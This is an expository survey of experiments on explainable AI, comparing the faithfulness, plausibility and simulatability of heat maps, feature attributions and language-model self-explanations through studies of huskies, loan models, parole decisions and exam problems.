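usefulness ratio = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

where accuracy means agreement with the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right. For example, Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from the activations in one of the network's last layers. After five images of huskies and wolves, people who had seen its maps predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen none. The ratio is 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39, and over all three sessions it was 1.34.

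Each experiment represented a different purpose for explanations. The first purpose was to discover a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, which relied on the background like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. The second was to learn what a classifier had noticed in leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third was to understand why a classifier often confuses kit foxes with red foxes in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Half of the answers about the huskies, wolves and foxes were wrong, so participants who simply named the animal would have predicted the classifier's answers badly.

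| Heat maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

*Significantly better than no explanation.

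Only SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image, helped significantly in two experiments. No method beat the baseline on the foxes. The ranking also changed with the task. Saliency, which marks the pixels the output is most sensitive to, came joint last of the six methods on huskies and joint first on leaves.

Colin and colleagues then compared these ratios with a deletion-based faithfulness score and found a weak, possibly negative relation. The least useful methods on the huskies and leaves had some of the highest faithfulness scores. Neither the faithfulness scores nor the complexity of the maps, which the researchers estimated by compressing them as image files, explained why every method failed on the foxes.

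Their explanation is that a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there. A map that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether the classifier responds to their length or their shape. This matters little for the huskies, because anyone can see that the highlighted area is snow. To test this explanation, they compared the regions highlighted in the two classes, using a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the maps were, and the regions looked most alike for the foxes.

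If this is right, adding the missing information should help. *CRAFT* (2022) describes a method that adds it by splitting a network's activations into recurring visual concepts and illustrating each with pieces of images. In the same three experiments, the method scored 1.53 on the huskies, 1.15 on the leaves and 0.87 on the foxes. People trained with it predicted more than 90% of the husky classifier's answers in every session. But on the foxes, where heat maps supposedly failed because they lacked this information, CRAFT did no better than the heat maps. Perhaps its concepts for the two kinds of fox also look alike, or the classifier's mistakes follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs.

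The comparison with faithfulness is limited because it covers six methods and one faithfulness metric, and a third of the data comes from a task on which none of the methods helped. Deletion scores may also fail to measure faithfulness, in which case their weak relation to usefulness is little evidence about faithfulness itself. The usefulness ratio is a prediction test, so in the terms used here it measures simulatability. Colin and colleagues therefore compared two proxies, and neither directly measures whether someone with a faithful heat map would repair a classifier or reject a wrong answer.

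### Heat maps of known accuracy

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt about the metric by constructing the explanations themselves. They drew curves with random ups and downs, then added a peak to half and a valley to the other half. A simulated AI, which was just a fixed rule, put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly tell which one determined the class unless a heat map highlighted it. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

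One group saw heat maps that covered exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the maps sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of each map overlapped with it. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right. Participants correctly predicted 69.0% with fully correct maps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%.

This is the clearest evidence that faithfulness matters, because nothing else about the maps differed between the groups. But the benefit did not rise steadily with faithfulness, and there was no meaningful difference between 55% and 70% overlap. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% overlap than at 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the true difference could be large or zero. Baer and colleagues point out that real explanation methods could plausibly differ in faithfulness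 by as much as 85% and 100% overlap do, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing the more faithful of two good methods is worthwhile.

Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the rest did little better than guessing. The maps showed where the decisive stretch was, but participants still had to work out that its direction determined the class. Colin and colleagues describe the same gap between "where" and "what". Fewer participants worked out the rule when the maps were less faithful, and at 70% and 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%.

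Faithfulness mattered as much as it could in this task, because participants had no other way to find the decisive stretch. A doctor reading a scan can also use years of training, and may manage with a less precise map or notice that a map makes no sense. Every group in the experiment saw some map, so it is also unclear whether the shifted maps did harm by misleading people or only by giving them no useful information.

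### Too much to take in

Simple models allow an even stricter test, because people can see the whole model. In the first experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, which are a completely faithful explanation, and others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but their rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments.

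People who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at anticipating its predictions. They did not follow those predictions any more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate on ordinary apartments. Among the people who had a model to help them, those who saw the inside of the eight-feature model were worst at anticipating its predictions, and their own price estimates were also the least accurate. Even eight numbers, far fewer than the millions in a neural network, were too many to be helpful.

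In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see that figure corrected the mistake less than those who could not, even though it should have helped them spot it. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note in a later experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. The explanation was correct throughout, so measuring its faithfulness could not have revealed the problem.

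### Answering the wrong question

An explanation can also be short and accurate without answering its user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with a family of popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. People often use the scores from these methods to judge what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

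The theorems apply to methods that satisfy two axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data:

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the person's data, Φ₁ to Φₚ are the scores of the *p* features, and E is the average over baseline cases *X*. Linearity requires that if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Both axioms sound like signs of a trustworthy method, and developers often promote them that way.

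Their drawback is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness alone determines the score. Three hypothetical models approve loans based on income. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $30,000.

| Model | Chance of approval at $30,000 | At $50,000 | At $55,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
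| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.20 |

Income has the same score in models A and B, but earning $5,000 more would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. The raise would have the same effect under models A and C, but their income scores have opposite signs. Each score correctly gives the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as advice about a raise.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the model can take flexible enough shapes, as neural networks can, and if some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both. It only needs to bend in the right way somewhere else. Suppose the applicant uses the score to decide between two hypotheses, that a raise would help and that it would not. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct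 conclusion when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. Then, whatever rule the applicant uses to interpret the score,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The word "guaranteed" matters because these results concern the worst case. An applicant who knew that approval never falls as income rises could rule out model B. The theorems do not show that SHAP is useless for the models people build. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues draw simple curves at random and prove that the sign of the score is wrong for at least a quarter of them. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and asked the two practical questions, whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients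 were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. The image results deserve less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and people don't seek advice about changing one pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite medical researchers who made this error, concluding that a rule for admitting patients to cancer trials had no effect on survival if its Shapley value was close to zero. A zero score does not support this, because a model's output could match its baseline average at one point and still change sharply when the input changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then running the model on altered inputs. In the loan example, this means entering $55,000. To check whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect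 more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

A faithful explanation may also fail to help because it describes the model, while the user wants to learn about the world. Suppose a blood test reads too high in some patients because of a fault in the machine, and a second reading measures only the fault. A good model will subtract the second reading from the first. A faithful explanation must then give the second reading a high score, although it has nothing to do with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods give importance to such variables. The high score is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know what the model uses, but it would mislead a doctor looking for signs of the disease.

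### When an unfaithful explanation helps

The other half of the argument is that people can benefit from an explanation that isn't faithful. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested something close to this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. This task is closer to everyday use of explanations than predicting the classifier's answer. Some participants also saw heat maps from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the classifier's confidence. Others saw maps from a program that outlines the main object in a photograph without access to the classifier.

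Across all the ImageNet photographs, including some altered to fool the classifier, people judged 72.6% of the answers correctly with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbation, 72.1% with the maps that ignored the classifier, and 72.4% with no map. The differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. On photographs of dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation (56.7%) than with the maps that ignored the classifier or with no map (both 61.7%).

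These figures show that connecting a heat map to the classifier had no measurable benefit, but they don't show that unfaithful maps help. The unaltered ImageNet photographs provide better evidence that they do. When the researchers weighted these to reflect how often easy and hard cases occur, people with any of the three kinds of map were about 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone, while people who saw only its confidence were 4 points more accurate. People who saw the maps that ignored the classifier rejected more of its answers, apparently because the maps made them more suspicious. This helped whenever the classifier was wrong. The benefit is real, but a warning to be careful might have achieved as much.

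Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores predicted how well people did with each map. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. This is limited evidence against faithfulness metrics, because the scores measure whether a map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The researchers also used only photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, where people just had to accept the answer, so the correlations don't show whether the scores predict how well a map helps people catch mistakes.

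A smaller experiment used a test closer to deletion. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) hid most of each photograph of a face, leaving only the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest. They asked 62 people whether the faces were happy or angry, and gave the same masked photographs to the model. People consistently did best with one of the three methods and worst with another, while the model's accuracy produced no clear ranking. However, the participants were judging the face, not the model, so a method that always left the mouth visible would help them whatever the model relied on. The results show that human and model rankings can differ, but the human ranking is not a better measure of how well the methods explain the model.

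### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

All these experiments measure success by how well readers of the explanation perform on average. That measure suits a doctor or an engineer, who wants to get the answer right and often learns later whether it was. It is less suitable for a court, where the explanation may be part of the grounds for a decision about someone else. This is the strongest case for insisting on faithfulness, and it is why Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge.

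Suppose a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend mainly because of their home address, but the explanation gives previous convictions as the reason. The judge finds this sensible. The defence lawyer checks the convictions, finds the record accurate and has nothing to contest. Without an explanation, the lawyer might have asked what the rating was based on, but now thinks that question has been answered. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily.

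Better decisions overall would not make up for giving people false reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, with its random highlights, might help a judge decide more cases correctly, but every defendant would still have received a false reason. The few whom the court wronged would have no way of showing that it had.

This case rests on what it means to be able to contest a decision, and experiments have so far added little evidence for it. Colin and colleagues tested maps that ignored the classifier and concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But those maps scored 0.95 and 0.94 in two experiments and 1.02 in the third, and these differences from no explanation are too small and inconsistent to be strong evidence.

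Accountability also requires less than a faithful account of the whole computation. The lawyer needs to know whether the address affected the rating, and can find out by having someone change the address and run the model again. A heat map or a list of scores is less useful for this, because the address could score zero and still have affected the rating.

Even a faithful ranking of the factors behind a decision can be an unstable basis for challenging it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, address and income often carry much of the same information, so two equally accurate versions of a model may rely on different ones. If retraining shifts the model from one to the other, a faithful ranking will change too, unless it leaves the two unordered.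 A defendant could therefore object that address ranked first, only for the developer to reply truthfully that it no longer does in the retrained model.

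## What does it show that people find an explanation convincing?

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people what they think of an explanation, or compare it with the reasons people would give themselves, and neither requires knowing how the model works. This is probably one reason it is popular. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria. Jin and colleagues nevertheless recommend against judging explanations by plausibility.

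### Overlap with people's own reasons

Overlap measures compare an explanation with the parts of each input that annotators marked as reasons for the right answer, such as words in a review or a region of a scan. The usual one is intersection over union, or IoU, which DeYoung and colleagues borrowed from computer vision and applied to words:

IoU = (number of words that both mark) / (number of words that either marks)

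Suppose a film review reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and an annotator marks "acting is superb" as the reason to call it positive. An explanation that marks "the acting is" gets a higher IoU than one that marks only "superb", even though it misses the most important word. The first explanation shares two words with the annotator's selection, out of four marked in total, so it scores 2/4 = 0.50. The second shares one word out of three and scores 1/3 = 0.33.

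Researchers often set a threshold that IoU must exceed to count as a match. In *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of social media posts for testing hate speech detectors, an explanation matches if its IoU with any of the human reasons is above 0.5. Both explanations of the film review would fail. For heat maps with graded scores, researchers also use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the map ranks the annotators' words above the other words.

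A second annotator might mark only "superb". The explanation that marks the same word would then score 1 and the other 0, which reverses their order. Such disagreements are common. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' agreement on which words were the reasons was 0.49 for *HateXplain* and 0.62 for a similar collection in Portuguese, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

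The choice of measure can also change which of two classifiers counts as more plausible. Muscato and colleagues trained one type of classifier twice, first on the words that most annotators had marked and then on the words that at least one annotator had marked. The first version scored lower than the second on IoU (0.141 against 0.495) but higher on AUPRC (0.745 against 0.239).

### Asking people what they think

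Ratings don't require marked words, but researchers ask quite different questions and often treat the answers as interchangeable. They may ask whether an explanation matches a doctor's own judgement, whether it helped, or whether the user is satisfied with the tool.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that users could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. People were equally satisfied with both, but only the actionable explanations improved their performance. A related study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), points out that from a survey alone, the placebic explanations might have seemed as good as the actionable ones, and neither kind better than no explanation. The satisfaction questions may have been insensitive to explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* suggests that people's ratings partly reflected how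 well they had done at the task, whatever explanation they had received.

People can also value an explanation that doesn't change what they do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a scheduling tool appreciated its explanations, and those who found it more explainable trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71). But the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. If they were reading the explanation instead of checking the plan, an explanation they liked could make mistakes harder to catch.

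*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which people preferred and trusted the tool that they did worse with, so preference can even be a misleading sign of usefulness. Replacing human raters with AI models would not necessarily help. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations also mislead models that judge answers about images.

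### Good reasons for wrong answers

In ordinary conversation, a good reason for a claim is some evidence that the claim is true. Jin and colleagues call this the validity assumption. It doesn't always hold even among people, but we regard someone who knowingly gives good reasons for a false conclusion as dishonest, which helps to discourage the practice. Explanation methods have no such constraint, and their designers rarely require convincing explanations to accompany correct answers.

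Suppose a developer has a finished classifier and chooses the explanation method that people find most convincing. The classifier still gives the same wrong answers, but more of them now come with a convincing explanation. Jin and colleagues call these misleading explanations. If the developer instead trains the classifier to rely on the features that people use, its explanations will look more sensible and its answers may become more accurate. But any improvement is in the classifier, so it is not evidence that the explanation method is good.

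Jin and colleagues also prove that explanations of this kind cannot make a person and a model together more accurate than the better of the two. In their simplified setting, the person accepts the model's answer if the explanation is convincing and otherwise gives their own. If convincing explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers, the person accepts the same share *q* of both, and the accuracy of the pair is

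*q* × (model's accuracy) + (1 − *q*) × (person's accuracy)

This is an average, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two accuracies. If the model is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time and *q* is 0.5, the pair gets 75%. If the explanations instead convince the person of 80% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the person accepts 64 right ones and 6 wrong ones. They answer the other 30 questions themselves and get 21 right, so the pair gets 85%. The explanations are now useful, although people may find them less convincing on average than before.

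The theorem does not show that plausible explanations are useless in practice, because real users have other ways of spotting a wrong answer. Its relevance depends on whether people accept answers because the explanations are plausible, and on whether plausibility is unrelated to correctness.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 scans each, first alone and then with a model's answer and a heat map. The surgeons rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. This fits the idea that plausible maps persuade people, but the study could not separate surgeons who accepted the model's answer from those who had already reached the same answer and may have rated its map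 higher for that reason.

The evidence on the second assumption is mixed. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same researchers found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong answers. But in another study of brain scans, they found correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 between an explanation's plausibility and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. There may have been a link between plausible explanations and correct answers in these tasks, but it was evidently weak.

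Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on the brain scans, and found that the methods with more plausible heat maps produced more misleading explanations. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high and the model's probability for the correct answer was much lower. The result is less informative because all the methods explained the same models, so a method with higher plausibility scores was almost certain to have more such cases.

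They propose to keep measuring plausibility but to reward a method for how strongly its plausibility correlates with correctness, so an explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object more fundamentally to pursuing plausibility, because the user wants to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. A developer who optimises for persuasion therefore has a different goal from the user, which Jacovi and Goldberg call an ethical issue.

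### Judging answers to exam problems

Language models make this concern more pressing, because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites several studies in which people found models' explanations of their own answers persuasive although the answers were wrong. One of these studies calls the effect "adversarial helpfulness".

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether different explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. All participants had finished high school, and most could not solve the problems but knew enough to follow an argument about them. They saw an answer to each problem from the language model DeepSeek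 R1 and judged whether it was correct. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's full chain of thought, and a third saw a short summary of it. A fourth saw a one-sided justification, written afterwards by a different model instructed to explain why the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

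Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

| What people saw | Answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy of judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
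| Chain of thought | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers conclude that chains of thought and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that they increase false trust compared with showing no explanation. Their figures do not support this. By their definition, all four kinds of explanation reduced false trust compared with showing only the answer. They mention this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones when they see no explanation. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave people some basis for judging the answers.

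As the last columns show, the chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so on these figures it was informative. Its readers judged as accurately as the readers of two-sided explanations. Only the one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, and it raised acceptance of right answers by more. The two-sided explanation clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones, and no other explanation did this except the summary, whose effects were slight.

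All of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, so two groups would have to differ in accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if the same person tends to make similar judgements on all eight problems. The largest difference was 6.6 points. For wrong answers alone, with about 100 judgements per group, the difference would have to be about 14 points. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these results.

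The helpfulness ratings differ by much more. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet the model that wrote the justifications had no part in producing the answers and no access to the reasoning behind them. A chain of thought may not be faithful either, but the model did write it while producing its answer. Participants were evidently rating how well the text made sense of the answer, although the question was about how the model had reached it.

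The ratings also didn't reliably indicate how well people judged the answers. When participants called a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them accurately. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% accurately. Two-sided explanations showed the reverse pattern, with 64.0% accuracy when people found them helpful and 50.9% when they did not. However, people gave these ratings after judging the answer, so they may have dismissed some reasoning because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

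Another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), varied persuasiveness directly. Explanations increased people's reliance on a fairly accurate AI, but making them more persuasive did not improve average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or only its prediction. This suggests that persuasion made some people give up their own judgement when it was better than the AI's.

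### Fairness charts in parole decisions

People may also dislike explanations that help them. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose records came from a Florida data set. The researchers had adjusted the data so that a candidate's race and sex were unrelated to their criminal record and to whether they reoffended.

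Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart indicated how biased the AI was for or against a racial group and how much each feature contributed to that bias. There was no real AI. The researchers made the recommendations right half the time and drew the charts from random numbers. To measure fairness, they compared how accurately each participant judged candidates of different races or sexes.

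| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy by race (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy by sex (percentage points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Rated usability (0 to 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |

By these measures, people made the fairest decisions with the version of the tool they found least usable. Overall accuracy stayed the same. A developer who chose among the three versions based on user ratings would have dropped the charts.

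But the fairness result may be an effect of the number of decisions. Someone who decides four cases of each race, and gets three right for one race and two for the other, has a gap of 25 points without being biased. Such chance gaps shrink as the number of cases grows. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps by race in the experiment were no larger than these. The gap by sex also fell by about as much as the gap by race, even though the charts concerned only race. This is easier to explain by chance than by anything people learned from the charts. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect of the number of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of the gaps.

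The drop in usability does not have this problem, so the experiment is better evidence that people disliked the charts than that the charts made them fairer. Usability also differs from plausibility, because a chart can be tiresome to read and still convince the reader that the AI is biased.

### What plausibility is good for

Plausibility still matters for explanations meant for people. An explanation that nobody understands or accepts cannot improve anyone's decisions, however faithful it is. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats plausibility as one of several requirements because it helps people understand and adopt an explanation. Implausible explanations can also do harm. *Perceived System Predictability* cites an image classification study in which such explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. A doctor who dismisses a reliable model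 because its heat maps look strange may miss out on its correct answers.

Ratings can also be accurate when people can judge what they need. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people had to find their way across maps they could only partly see. A computer model had sorted explanations into good, medium and bad by how much they should help with this task. People rated the good ones as more helpful, and people given better explanations took shorter routes. But these explanations described the surroundings, and readers can tell fairly easily whether such information would help them choose a route. People who read an explanation of a model's answer usually can't see the process it describes, so they have much less to base a rating on.

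Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations are easier to understand, but argue that people can understand an explanation that isn't plausible. A heat map that highlights the corner of an X-ray is puzzling on its own. If a caption adds that the model is reading a hospital's label there, a doctor will understand the explanation at once and have good reason to distrust the answer, because the label isn't a sensible basis for it.

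## How is it tested whether an explanation lets someone predict the model?

People's opinions of an explanation reveal little about what they have learned from it, so many researchers set them a task instead. In a simulation test, an observer predicts a model's output without an explanation and then with one. The score is the difference:

simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it)

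Accuracy again means agreement with the model. The comparison is needed because an observer can often predict a good model's output just by answering the question correctly. If observers predict 70% of the outputs without explanations and 78% with them, the explanations account for only 8 percentage points.

In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, as most researchers now run it, the observer sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a changed version of that input.

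### Explanations that give away the answer

Forward simulation has a weakness called label leakage, in which the explanation contains the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. A model explained its answer by writing that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. An observer can then pick "exhaustion" from the options without learning anything about how the model chose it.

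Throwing out every leaking explanation would leave very few. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's own explanations leak about 85% of the time on one set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They instead ask the observer, in their case a small language model, to predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. They calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two groups equal weight:

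leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary average is (80 × 30 − 20 × 5) / 100 = 23 points. The adjusted score is (30 − 5) / 2 = 12.5 points.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the observer predicted 92.3% of one model's answers from its explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers from theirs. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the people. Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, and the adjusted score had no clear relation to the ratings.

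However, the adjustment only limits how much leakage affects the score. The observer can still get the answer directly from a leaking explanation, so much of that group's gain may be unrelated to the model's reasons. In the example above, the leaking group adds 15 points and the others subtract 2.5. Also, when 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%.

### Predicting answers to new questions

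Counterfactual simulation avoids most of this problem, because stating the answer to one question doesn't settle the answer to another. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used it to test language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says they can't, the explanation has still given the reader a false idea of the model.

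Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation, and kept those for which the explanation implied an answer. They then calculated two scores:

precision = (questions on which the implied answer matches the model's) / (all the questions kept)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between the questions kept)

Suppose the explanation "all birds can fly" implies "yes" for penguins, ostriches, sparrows and pigeons. If the model outputs "yes" only for sparrows and pigeons, precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Generality is higher if the explanation also implies answers to more varied questions, such as whether a bird could cross a river without a bridge.

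The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now of historical interest. On yes/no questions that require several facts, with people as observers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, with GPT-4 as the observer, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation, with a correlation of about 0.02.

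As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a very bad explanation. But it has no baseline of predictions made without an explanation, so it can't show how much a normal explanation helps. Even without one, random guessing would match half of the yes/no answers, and a well-informed reader would match many more.

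### Self-explanations of recent models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, adds the missing comparison. It covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions based on seven well-known data sets and explained its answers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Five other language models then acted as observers and predicted the model's answer to a similar case. In six of the data sets, the similar case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers took cases from existing data because cases edited by a language model can be incoherent, such as a medical record that contradicts itself.

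An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This is a normalized gain of 9.55 / 27.5 = 34.7%, so the explanations eliminated about a third of the errors. All 18 models' explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably do better.

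The normalized gain varied widely between data sets. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the accident dilemmas, where the explanations of some smaller models made predictions worse (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%). Across all the data sets, all five observers were wrong despite the explanation in about 5% to 15% of cases. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, though the observers might have got some of those cases wrong without them.

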